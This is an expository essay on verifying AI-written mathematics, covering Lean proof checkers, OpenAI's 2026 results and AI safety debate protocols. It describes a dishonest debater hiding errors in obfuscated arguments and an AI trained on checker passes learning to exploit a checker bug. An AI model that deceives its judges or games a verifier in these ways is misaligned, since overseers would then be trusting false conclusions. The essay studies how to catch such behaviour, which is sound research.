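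Duede and Davey claim that a computer's output gives mathematical knowledge directly only if the computation is transparent to its users. They also claim that an opaque system can still lead to such knowledge if it stores a proof, even one too long for anyone to read. The proof has to be in a formal language so that a simple program can check every inference. Users of that program could say, for example, that it is now confirming that inference 15,435 correctly uses *modus ponens*, the rule that leads from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". If the program finds no errors, they know that a correct proof exists and therefore that the conclusion is true. They know this from the checker, which they understand, so the model that wrote the proof can remain opaque.

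### What a proof checker does

Suppose someone wants to prove that every whole number n divisible by 6 is also divisible by 3. A formal proof could go like this:

1. n = 6 × k for some whole number k (assumption).
2. 6 × k = (3 × 2) × k (calculation).
3. (3 × 2) × k = 3 × (2 × k) (earlier theorem about multiplication).
4. n = 3 × (2 × k) (from lines 1, 2 and 3).
5. There is a whole number m such that n = 3 × m (from line 4, with 2 × k as m).

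The checker can check this proof without any idea of what a number is. It compares line 1 with the assumption in the theorem. For line 2 it multiplies 3 by 2 and gets 6. For line 3 it looks up the earlier theorem, (a × b) × c = a × (b × c), replaces the letters with 3, 2 and k, and compares the result with the line symbol by symbol. For line 4 it confirms that the right side of each equation is the left side of the next. For line 5 it replaces m with 2 × k, which gives line 4 again. Finally it compares line 5 with the conclusion of the theorem. If somebody had used 3 × k as m, the checker would have got n = 3 × (3 × k), which doesn't match line 4, and would have rejected the proof.

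Lean does the same thing in a different form. A proof in Lean is an expression built from assumptions and earlier theorems. Every expression has a type, and the type of a proof is the claim it proves. If f is a proof of "if P then Q" and p is a proof of P, Lean treats f as a function that turns proofs of P into proofs of Q, so f(p) has type Q. Applying f to a proof of some other claim causes an error. The kernel, a comparatively small part of Lean that decides whether a proof is accepted, works out the type of the whole expression and compares it with the statement of the theorem.

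People seldom write these expressions by hand. Instead, they use tactics, which are tools that search for the next part of a proof. DeDeo and Duede (2026) note in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* that a powerful tactic may do this in a way that people find mysterious. This doesn't affect the check, because the kernel tests the finished expression however the tactic found it.

The origin of the whole proof is irrelevant for the same reason. The kernel receives a statement and a proof, with no information about who or what wrote them, so it checks a proof by 10,000 agents the same way it checks one by a student. Unlike a language model's confirmation of its own premise, the kernel's result doesn't depend on anything the model learned. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the check, so nobody has to take OpenAI's word for the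 mathematics.

A proof's origin could still matter if the checker has a bug. Suppose that one in a million faulty proofs triggers the bug and passes. Mathematicians who submit 1,000 faulty proofs have a 0.1% chance of getting at least one through. An AI system that produces a million faulty proofs and keeps whatever passes has a 63% chance. If developers train the system by rewarding it for passing, it might even learn to exploit the bug. A checker that has worked well on human-written proofs for years may therefore need more testing before anyone relies on it for AI-written ones.

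### Who has checked the checker?

Duede and Davey borrow a distinction from the philosopher Kathleen Creel. A program is algorithmically transparent if people understand the rules it follows, and structurally transparent if they can read its code and see how the code carries out those rules. A proof checker can be transparent in both ways, but a trained neural network is transparent in neither. Duede and Davey accept that nobody can follow a long computation while it runs, but hold that people may trust it unless something suggests a fault.

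Most mathematicians who use Lean have never read the kernel's code. Those who have read it still rely on a compiler to translate it into processor instructions, and on the processor itself. An ordinary user therefore trusts the checker mainly because other people have examined it. Mathematicians trust one another's theorems in the same way, so it would be unfair to count this against Lean alone, but it does weaken the claim that the user knows the result by reason alone. It also suggests that Duede and Davey's claim depends heavily on the qualifier "in principle".

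The same kernel checks every proof, so testing it improves the support for all of them, whereas a person who has read one manuscript has to start again with the next. Programmers have also written separate checkers for Lean's proofs. If two checkers each passed one faulty proof in 1,000 and their mistakes were independent, both would pass only one in a million. But if their programmers had worked from the same mistaken description of the rules, the second checker might catch no errors that the first missed.

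Burge contrasts the transparent computer with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. Srinivasa Ramanujan, who filled notebooks with formulas and gave few proofs, may be the nearest real example. Others can have good inductive grounds for believing such a person, but Duede and Davey deny that such grounds give them mathematical knowledge.

One difficulty is that memory is opaque too. Nobody can say what their neurons do when they recall a lemma, and Burge doesn't require them to. He could answer that memory returns something the person once worked out, whereas nobody else has followed any of the genius's reasoning. Nobody has followed all 17 million lines of Lean that Levent Alpöge offered for the Riemann Hypothesis either, but anyone who learns the rules can pick one of those lines and check that it follows them, while the genius provides no steps to check.

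This gives the checker's users a different kind of support than the genius's followers have, but not necessarily more. A genius who had made one mistake in a million claims would be safer to trust than a checker with a known bug. An engineer deciding whether to rely on a theorem needs to know how likely it is to be false, and can't learn that from the distinction between mathematical knowledge and inductive support.

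### Is the formal statement the right one?

According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), people must still do the "crucial bit of verification", which is confirming that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. DeDeo and Duede call this match between statement and intended meaning adequate representation, and describe a case in which it failed. In an early attempt to formalise the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about pairs of odd prime numbers, the proof passed in Isabelle, another proof checker. But the definition of "prime" contained a mistake, and no number satisfied it. The formal theorem was therefore true simply because there were no primes that could contradict it.

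Trying to prove in Isabelle that 7 is prime would have exposed the mistake. So would trying to prove Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes, because it implies that primes exist, which nobody could have proved from the faulty definition. Formalisers test their definitions on examples like these, as programmers test software. Sidharth Hariharan, who co-leads a project to formalise a theorem about packing spheres, told DeDeo and Duede that such testing usually catches bugs but "is certainly not foolproof". DeDeo and Duede conclude that people can have only inductive grounds for thinking that a formal statement is the right one. This seems correct, though the grounds can be very strong for a definition that thousands of other theorems already use.

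A reader who only wants to know whether the result is true can let the kernel check the proof. They still need to read the final statement, the definitions it depends on, and any axioms, which are claims the proof assumes and which a Lean command can list. For a famous problem, someone else may have already written the statement. Lean's public library, mathlib, has contained a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis for several years, so anyone who proves exactly that statement could not have made it easier to prove.

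The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, A to D, and asks for a proof of any one of them. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D, which, unlike A and B, allow an outside force to act on the fluid. OpenAI's fluid starts at rest and would stay at rest without a force, so the result leaves open whether an unforced fluid can ever reach unlimited speed. Someone who heard only that the Navier–Stokes equations "break down" could easily believe more than the code proves.

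The formal definition of "smooth" matters as well. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the strategy that OpenAI's agents built on. They combined infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow into a single flow that reaches unlimited speed, but the force they needed wasn't smooth enough to meet the terms of the prize, as Quanta Magazine explains. If the formal definition had been slightly too loose, the kernel would have accepted a proof that used something close to their earlier construction.

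### Which argument has the checker confirmed?

Even if the formal statement is right, the formal proof may not follow the written one. DeDeo and Duede say that a formal proof tracks a written proof if each written step corresponds to one or more formal steps, and the formal steps depend on one another in the same way as the written ones. They illustrate the problem with a flawed proof of Euclid's theorem. Suppose N is the largest prime, and let M be the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to N, plus 1. Dividing M by any whole number from 2 to N leaves a remainder of 1, so M is prime. But M is larger than N, so N isn't the largest prime.

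The flaw is in the step "therefore M is prime". If N is 5, M is 5! + 1, or (1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5) + 1 = 121. This isn't divisible by 2, 3, 4 or 5, but it isn't prime because it equals 11². The usual proof shows only that M has some prime factor, which must be larger than N, as 11 is here. Lean accepts Euclid's theorem because it can check a correct proof, which confirms the flawed argument's conclusion but doesn't show that its reasoning is valid.

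The flawed step can be defended because the proof has already assumed, for contradiction, that N is the largest prime. Since 5 isn't the largest prime, 121 is not a counterexample to the step in that context. If N were the largest prime, every prime would be one of the numbers up to N, so no prime could divide M. Any number above 1 that isn't prime has a smaller prime factor, so M would have to be prime. The written proof leaves out this fact about prime factors, and a reader can't tell whether the writer had it in mind or believed that the step works for every N. Someone who tried to formalise this argument line by line would soon find that it needs the extra fact, but a formal proof of the theorem by another route wouldn't reveal the gap.

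The Navier–Stokes paper has this problem on a larger scale, since Anders Hansen's team found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to it. DeDeo and Duede suggest three kinds of evidence that a formal proof matches a written one: the two have a similar structure, somebody translated one into the other step by step, or each helps to explain difficult passages in the other. People who formalise a proof by hand usually provide the second kind, because the work is so hard that they need a detailed plan based on the original. When an AI system writes the formal proof, there may be no such plan.

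A formal proof can also differ from the written one because it has to use the definitions in the mathlib library, which earlier contributors chose for their own projects. The formal proof's size is less of an obstacle than one might expect. The written proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result about sets of numbers and how they add, has about 13,000 words and 17 labelled statements, while the Lean version has at least 910 declarations. DeDeo and Duede see an advantage in this, since a reader can see what each declaration is meant to establish and can compare many small claims more easily than a few large ones.

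### Does correctness make a proof valuable?

In late February 2026, AI tools made by the company Math, Inc. completed a Lean formalisation of Maryna Viazovska's theorem on packing spheres in eight dimensions. A group including Hariharan had been working on the formalisation. The logician Jeremy Avigad called it "close to worthless" on its own, because nobody had doubted the theorem. According to DeDeo and Duede, he thought the participants had wanted to understand the proof better and build up the library for future work.

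Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that a proof can be correct without having epistemic value. They count a proof as correct if somebody could translate it into a formal proof, and as having epistemic value if it serves the purposes for which mathematicians want proofs. On their account, a correct proof may lack epistemic value because its result bears on nothing else or because the way it establishes the result teaches nobody anything. They quote the mathematician William Thurston, who thought the controversy over the four colour theorem had little to do with doubts about its truth and more to do with people wanting to understand why it was true. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard made a similar complaint about the Navier–Stokes proof when he told NPR how difficult it had been to extract any understanding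 from it.

Weatherall and Wolfson also argue that correctness isn't necessary. Henri Poincaré's papers founding algebraic topology, which began to appear in 1895, were full of errors. For instance, he claimed that any closed three-dimensional space with the same homology as a sphere (roughly, the same kinds of holes) must be a sphere. He later found a counterexample, which led him to the Poincaré conjecture, and mathematicians worked on that conjecture for about a century. Gottlob Frege's attempt to derive mathematics from logic contained a contradiction. When Bertrand Russell discovered it, he set off decades of work on the foundations of mathematics. Weatherall and Wolfson see formal logic as a mathematical model of how mathematicians reason. In their view, a proof isn't wrong because it doesn't fit the model, just as Mercury's orbit isn't wrong because it doesn't quite fit Newton's theory.

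Weatherall and Wolfson are convincing about why people do mathematics, but a proof can be worthless to mathematicians and still show that its conclusion is true. They accept that satisfactory justification ultimately needs correct arguments. Their historical examples also depend on somebody finding the error. If mathematicians had gone on believing Poincaré's false claim, nobody would have asked the better question.

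They add that mathematicians almost never settle a disagreement over a proof by formalising it. That may be changing, since most mathematicians accepted the Navier–Stokes result within two weeks, largely because its Lean code had passed. Understanding can still improve such a check, because someone who knows why a theorem should hold can test its formal statement on cases whose answers they already know.

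### OpenAI's releases in 2026

A checker can help only if somebody has formalised the result. In February OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By the summer OpenAI had published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents ten new results by an early version of GPT‑6 Astra. The model formalised the argument for each result in Lean.

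Mathematicians who read the accompanying paper of nearly 250 pages still had complaints. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it, although OpenAI had announced that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. Lean can't detect missing citations because it checks only whether a proof is valid.

The Navier–Stokes result came out in September with Lean code. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for solving the problem, described it as "apparently" solved and said the proof still needed examination, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

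The 722 manuscripts of October belong to 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean version after the first corrections. If each family has one main result, about 156 results had a formal proof and 216 did not. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results could have problems and promised to add more Lean proofs.

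One mistake can spread through such a collection. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the sign error behind the three withdrawals was in one manuscript but invalidated a construction that the other two relied on. A proof checker would have rejected the wrong sign because the two sides of the calculation wouldn't have matched, but it wouldn't have detected the citation problems that OpenAI corrected elsewhere.

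Outside experts had confirmed little of the collection by mid-October. OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish the results, but the group said publicly that its involvement wasn't a validation, according to Mediafax. *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua, relays Melissa Lee's account of a senior colleague who looked up the manuscript on a problem he had long found interesting. He found it so hard to follow that he would have rejected it at once if a journal had sent it to him. Lee asked OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol about one of the best-known claims and got the answer that the proof was a serious hallucination. That isn't strong evidence either way, since a language model's assessment of a proof is another informal reading.

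Some of the most famous claims were unconfirmed. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems, and a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the inputs at which it equals zero. In the October manuscript, OpenAI claims that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The Riemann Hypothesis is the stronger claim that every zero, apart from some well-understood negative ones, has a real part of exactly 1/2. If the Lean proof that Alpöge announced in November holds up, OpenAI's weaker claim is true, and a reader can accept it without knowing whether the manuscript contains a mistake.

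## Can a checker verify an argument too long to read in full?

A proof checker checks every line of a formal proof, but most arguments have no formal version, and a person can't read every line of a very long one. Reading a small random sample can easily miss a single error. If exactly one of an argument's 1,000 steps is wrong, a reader who picks 50 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it, and would have to read 950 to have a 95% chance.

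Random samples are better at showing how common errors are than at finding a single one. If 100 of an argument's 1,000 steps were wrong, a random sample of 50 would miss them all less than 1% of the time. Checking a few dozen citations can therefore show whether a report's citations are mostly accurate. But one wrong step is enough to ruin a proof without redundancy, and a sample of 50 could easily miss it. Even if 30 of the 1,000 steps were wrong, the sample would contain no errors about 21% of the time.

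A checker needs help to catch a single error by reading only a small part of an argument. The author can rewrite the argument so that any error in the original shows up in almost every part of the new version, or an opponent can point to the error.

### Testing a product with random sums

Suppose an AI system is asked to multiply two matrices (tables of numbers), A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Each entry of the product AB combines a row of A with a column of B, so the top left entry is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The whole product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the system gives the answer C, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51).

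The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick test for such answers in the 1970s. The checker tosses a coin to choose a 0 or a 1 for each column of C, which gives a random vector such as (0, 1). The checker then multiplies B by the vector, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times the vector. If C is right, the two always agree. With (0, 1), multiplying by B gives (6, 8) and then multiplying by A gives (22, 50), but C times the vector is (22, 51), so C is wrong. With (1, 0), both results are (19, 43) and the test misses the error, because the 0 removes the second column from the calculation.

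Each trial of the test misses a false product with probability at most one half. If C is wrong, some row contains a wrong entry, and we can suppose that the coin for that entry's column is tossed last. For this row, the two results differ by the total of the errors in the columns whose coins gave 1. If that total is zero before the last toss, a 1 adds the wrong entry's error, so the results differ. If it is not zero, a 0 leaves it unchanged, so the results also differ. Twenty independent trials therefore all miss a false product with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

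Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications of individual numbers, while 20 trials take at most 60 million. If C has a single wrong entry, recomputing one random entry would find it only one time in a million. The random sums do much better because each one mixes entries from the whole table.

The limit on misses holds for every false product, so the checker doesn't need to know anything about the system that produced it. But the system mustn't have access to the coin tosses in advance. If it had access to them and the vector was going to be (1, 0), it could put all its errors in the second column, where the check would miss them.

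### Proofs that spread their errors

In an interactive proof, a prover with a lot of computing power answers a checker's random questions. Suppose the prover claims that "x or y" is true for all four combinations of truth values. It is actually true for only three, because it is false when x and y are both false. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the formula x + y − xy gives the truth value of "x or y", so the prover is claiming that the formula's four values add up to 4. The checker could add up these four values directly, but with 100 variables there would be about 10³⁰ values.

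The checker instead asks for the sum over both values of y, written as a formula in x. The right answer is x + 1, which gives 1 when x is 0 and 2 when x is 1, for a total of 3. To defend the total of 4, the prover has to send a different formula, such as 2x + 1, which gives 1 and 3. The checker now picks a random x from 0 to 100, say 5, and from here on both sides replace every result with its remainder after division by 101. The false formula gives 11 and the right one gives 6. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the false formula would have matched the right one for only one of the 101 possible choices (here x = 0).

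The prover must now defend the claim that x + y − xy, with x = 5, adds up to 11 over the two values of y. The checker asks for a formula in y, picks a random y, and calculates x + y − xy directly. The false claim has at most a 2/101 chance, or about 2%, of surviving both rounds. The checker can make this chance as small as it likes by using a prime larger than 101. With 100 variables, 100 rounds replace the 10³⁰ additions. Longer statements need curves instead of straight lines, but two different curves of this kind also meet in only a few places.

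In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question.

In a probabilistically checkable proof, the prover writes the proof out once in a redundant form, and the checker reads a few random places in it without questioning the prover. To see how redundancy helps, suppose a proof consists of the numbers 3 and 5. Extending them along a straight line gives 3, 5, 7, 9, 11. Changing the 5 to a 6 gives 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, so every number except the first changes. Similarly, exactly one polynomial curve of degree 999 or less passes through any 1,000 numbers. If the prover writes out the curve's height at 100,000 points, changing one of the original numbers changes at least 99,001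 of the heights.

The checker can test, without a correct copy to compare against, whether these heights lie on a single curve of the right kind and whether that curve satisfies equations that express the rules of proof. A prover whose proof has an invalid step must violate one of these conditions in a large share of the places. Computer scientists proved in 1992 that a checker can read the same number of bits however long the proof is and still reject any false claim at least half the time. As with Freivalds's test, repeating the check makes missing a false claim as unlikely as one wants.

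These methods work only if somebody can write the rules for a valid step as equations. In the example, x stands for a truth value, but the checker could catch the prover by setting x to 5 because the formula still gives a number there. Nobody has a formula for whether a study of minimum wages is well designed, so a checker can't test that claim in the same way. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, think it implausible that the methods could apply to human judgement, because one would essentially have to "read the code" that implements that judgement. Once an argument is fully formal, an ordinary proof checker can usually read all of it anyway.

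### Letting an opponent find the error

AI debate is similarly meant to reduce how much a human judge has to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Each system tries only to win. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, training systems to win debates should also train them to give honest answers.

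*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a piece of software. One system writes the code, and a second claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing through it. The second disputes one line of the trace, which calls a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the version in use doesn't match the documentation. A person can settle that by looking up the version, without understanding the rest of the code.

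Irving and colleagues show how a dispute over the number of primes up to some limit can narrow to one step. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are really six. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range. If she correctly counts four primes up to 8, she must claim three from 9 to 16, where there are only two (11 and 13). Her opponent, Bob, points to that half. Alice then claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob points to 13–16. She now claims one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob points to 15–16, Alice has to name 15 as the prime, and the judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5. The judge has only added small numbers and tested one number, and doubling the limit adds only one round.

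Bob's part is much harder, because he can't tell which half contains the lie without knowing how many primes each half has. This matters for the main theorem in the 2018 paper, which states that for any problem in PSPACE, some judge with limited computing time can reach the right answer through a debate of limited length. Without a debate, a judge who sees one system's answer and supporting evidence can handle only problems whose answers come with a certificate that is quick to check.

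The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power, and that the judge is an algorithm that always applies the right test to the final statement. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and leave the question of whether people can judge such debates to experiments. In their small experiment, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two systems arguing for different digits chose the pixels. According to Li and colleagues, later experiments with language models gave some evidence that debate helps certain weaker models judge other models' answers.

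If the debaters are that powerful, the judge has very little to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a computation made of simple operations, each of which combines two earlier results. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads the location of that operation, Alice's result for it and the two results that went into it. For 2²⁰ (about a million) operations, the location takes 20 bits and the three results take one bit each, so the judge reads 23 bits in all. A random sample of the same size would almost certainly miss a single error.

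Bob doesn't need unlimited computing power if Alice writes everything out, since he can check her results one by one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) uses this to show that an honest debater with limited computing time can win. But somebody has to produce the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large program, that would mean documentation explaining how and why every piece of the code works. An AI system may reach a conclusion quickly but be unable to write out such an argument in any reasonable time.

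### Arguments whose errors nobody can find

Researchers hoped that debaters could leave most of a huge argument unwritten and expand only the part in dispute. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested this by having people debate physics questions in front of human judges. At first, dishonest debaters won by being evasive or ambiguous. New rules helped with that. One let an opponent question somebody who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. But the dishonest side could still build arguments with a fatal error that neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments and had no solution to them.

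Suppose Alice argues that N is prime, but it is actually the product of two large primes. Bob can tell that she is wrong without knowing the factors, by using a test that every odd prime p passes, which is that dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p leaves a remainder of 1. For example, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, which shows that 91 is composite but doesn't reveal that it is 7 × 13.

Alice splits the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into ten intervals and claims that each one contains no factor of N. Exactly one claim is false, because N has two prime factors and the smaller is below the square root. If N is 91, Bob soon finds the 7. But if N is RSA‑2048, a 617-digit number designed to be hard to factor, tracing the false claim to a single number means factoring N, and there is no known way for an ordinary computer to do that in a reasonable time. If Bob guesses, he has a one in ten chance of picking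 the right interval, which Alice then splits into ten more. Reaching a single number takes about 308 rounds, so his chance of finding the factor is about one in 10³⁰⁸.

Alice can also make the same complaint about Bob's argument. It depends on a proof that the primality test works, and she can claim that this proof contains a mistake she can't find. The judge then has two long arguments, and each side insists that the other's contains an error it can't locate. Every step the judge checks in Bob's argument is right, and so is almost every step in Alice's.

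Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a real debate. Bob could explain that checking the proof of a primality test is much easier than factoring, so Alice ought to be able to find any mistake in it. He could also multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the product. If she again claimed that there were no factors, he could produce them, although she could avoid this by answering that she doesn't know.

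That way out was not available for their physics questions. Their general recipe for building arguments of this kind defends a false claim F by taking a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and asserting both "A" and "if A then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false, and if A is false, the first one is. Only someone who knows whether A is true can tell which assertion is false. Each assertion can be defended in the same way with a new statement, which doubles the number of assertions but still leaves exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and a judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find it true.

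An honest argument can look much the same. In some of the honest arguments Barnes and Christiano tried to write out, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident about a single small claim to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to expect. They concluded that debate can verify an argument only if the argument is short enough for random checks to find an error, or robust enough that its conclusion holds unless it contains many errors.

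### The prover-estimator protocol

In the debates above, Bob has to find the false claim. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 protocol, Bob (the estimator) only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, and Alice (the prover) has to show where his estimates are wrong.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw with Bob's probability matches her answer.
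2. Alice states whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, about right or too low. She then breaks the claim into subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for each possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out whether it makes the current claim true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
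5. Alice chooses a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim.
6. In the last round, a human judge rules on the remaining claim, and this ruling replaces the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes grow each round, so the loss from a mistake exposed late in the debate outweighs earlier gains from hiding it. Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 90%. Alice says this is too high and breaks the claim into two subclaims that must both be true. Bob gives each subclaim 80%, independently of the other. Together these imply only 64% for the original claim, so on average Alice gains 0.26 times that round's stake.

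Bob can now deal with the argument about N. He has run the primality test, so he gives "N is prime" a probability of nearly zero. When Alice presents her ten intervals, he says that exactly one contains a factor and gives each a 10% chance, which is consistent with his first answer. To make money from these estimates, Alice would have to know which interval contains the factor. If she picks one without knowing, it probably contains none, and Bob's 10% was only slightly wrong. In the next round he gives each smaller interval 1%, which is even closer to the truth.

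Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who can limit her gains in this way with only moderately more computation than she needs. The proof builds Bob's strategy by repeatedly correcting his estimates using the true answers. Nobody could do this for a question whose answer is unknown. The theorem therefore shows that a good estimator exists, but leaves open whether training would produce one. The computation allowed to Bob also contains a factor that grows eightfold with each additional subclaim in a round, reaching about a billion for ten subclaims and about a billion billion for 20.

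### Stability

An honest Alice must also be able to win. This requires that she can answer all her subclaims correctly and that her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim's true answer is replaced by a wrong one with probability at most ε, the answer to the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε.

Suppose the main claim is that most of 99 studies support a drug, and 66 do. At least 17 of the 66, or about a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 studies supported the drug, a single error would be enough, and ρ would be 50. In Adams and Levine's telephone survey, 30 of 629 answers had to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ was about 21, which is why a 1% error rate for each answer gave a limit of 21%. When a conclusion needs all its subclaims, ρ equals the number of subclaims and the limit is the same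 as Adams's.

The stability condition is easy to get wrong. An earlier preprint of the 2025 paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed the error, and a version dated July 2026 has the corrected definition. According to the acknowledgements, the proof assistant Lean also exposed gaps in one author's understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

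Without the condition, Bob could spread a large error over many subclaims. If Alice's argument depends on 100 subclaims all being true, he can rate each one 99% likely and still conclude that the main claim is probably false. Alice knows they are all true, but she can gain very little by challenging an estimate that is only one percentage point too low, so the protocol can't distinguish her honest argument from an obfuscated one.

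This leaves much of the practical problem unsolved. Barnes and Christiano had already accepted that robust arguments could be verified, but they worried that many important decisions don't have one. For instance, a claim that a program has no security holes is false if any part of the program has one. Long experience with similar cases may also justify an expert's 90% confidence, even if the expert can't give an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An AI system that has learned to recognise something in this way may have no stable argument to offer.

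Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. If an honest Alice has only an unstable argument, she loses, and the judge misses a true conclusion but doesn't accept a false one. She also needs only one stable argument. They think people should be suspicious anyway of a conclusion that depends very precisely on many rough judgements. For mathematics, where such dependence is normal, they suggest requiring Lean proofs and keeping debate for the rest.

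The reply is convincing about when to withhold trust, but it is less helpful to someone who has to decide whether to install the program, since refusing to accept the argument doesn't show whether there is a security hole. Better evidence can sometimes make an argument more stable. In the software example, Alice could supply enough overlapping tests that no single one matters much. But tests can't cover everything, and a rare fault would be in the parts they miss.

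Even a stable argument can take many debates to check. The difference between what an honest and a dishonest Alice can earn shrinks by a factor of ρ with each level of subclaims. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, it could take about a million (4¹⁰) debates to detect the difference. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice is also an average over many questions. It gives her a reason to answer most of them correctly, but the outcome of a single debate doesn't verify its conclusion.

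### Back to random checks

Li and colleagues' protocol of October 2026 removes this last limitation. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and states which of them are true. Bob either shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case Alice loses at once, or picks a subclaim at random to examine further. If Alice claims that 66 of 99 studies support the drug when most don't, at least 17 of the 66 must be false, so picking one of them at random catches a false one at least a quarter of the time. If she claims exactly 50 supporting studies, Bob objects that the argument is too sensitive. He would make the same objection to the ten intervals in the argument about N if the agreed limit on ρ is below ten.

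Bob only needs to work out how much each subclaim matters to the conclusion and choose the important ones more often; he doesn't need to know which one is false. The guarantee also applies to each conclusion separately. With three levels, 99 subclaims at each branching and ρ no higher than 4, a single run catches a false conclusion with probability at least 1/64, and 300 runs catch it more than 99% of the time. The judge answers one question per run, whereas reading the whole argument would mean judging nearly a million claims (99³).

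Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgement only by asking for rulings. An argument that is highly sensitive at every level will therefore need very many rulings under any debate rules. To avoid this, a protocol would have to use some further fact about how people judge.

In all these theorems, the judge's rulings are correct by definition. If the judge instead got 2% of them wrong, an honest Alice would lose about six times over 300 runs through the judge's mistakes, while a dishonest one might lose only ten or eleven times. Telling the two apart would take more runs and a good estimate of the judge's error rate.

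## How reliably do people and AI systems find errors in written reasoning?

When an argument has no formal version, a person or another AI system has to read the steps and decide whether they hold. How likely an accepted argument is to be sound depends partly on the share of sound arguments the checker accepts and the share of unsound arguments it accepts, called its false acceptance rate. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of sound arguments and 10% of unsound ones, and half of the arguments it receives are sound. Out of 1,000 arguments, it accepts 475 sound ones and 50 unsound ones, so the probability that an accepted argument is sound is 475/525, or about 90%.

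A pass from the same checker is weaker evidence when fewer of the author's arguments are sound. If only 100 of the 1,000 arguments are sound, the checker passes 95 sound ones and 90 unsound ones, so only 51% of the arguments it passes are sound. A single accuracy figure can hide how well a checker finds errors. If 90% of the arguments are sound, a checker that approves everything is right 90% of the time but finds no errors.

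### Right answers from wrong steps

A grader can compare the final answer with a known one (outcome grading) or examine each step (process grading). *PRIME* (Wang, Guo et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with a circle of radius 2. Someone who calculates its area with the circumference formula, 2πr, happens to get the correct answer, 4π. Outcome grading passes this solution, but process grading fails it. With a radius of 3, the same mistake would give 6π instead of 9π.

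Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained language models on grade-school problems, grading either the final answers or the reasoning steps. The two methods led to similar rates of wrong answers, but sound reasoning required grading the steps or using a learned grader that imitated step grading. Their best system cut the share of right answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%. Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's verify step by step*, collected about 800,000 human labels for single steps in solutions to competition problems. They trained one grader on step labels and another on final answers, then used each to select the best of 1,860 attempts at every problem. The step grader selected a right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the answer grader.

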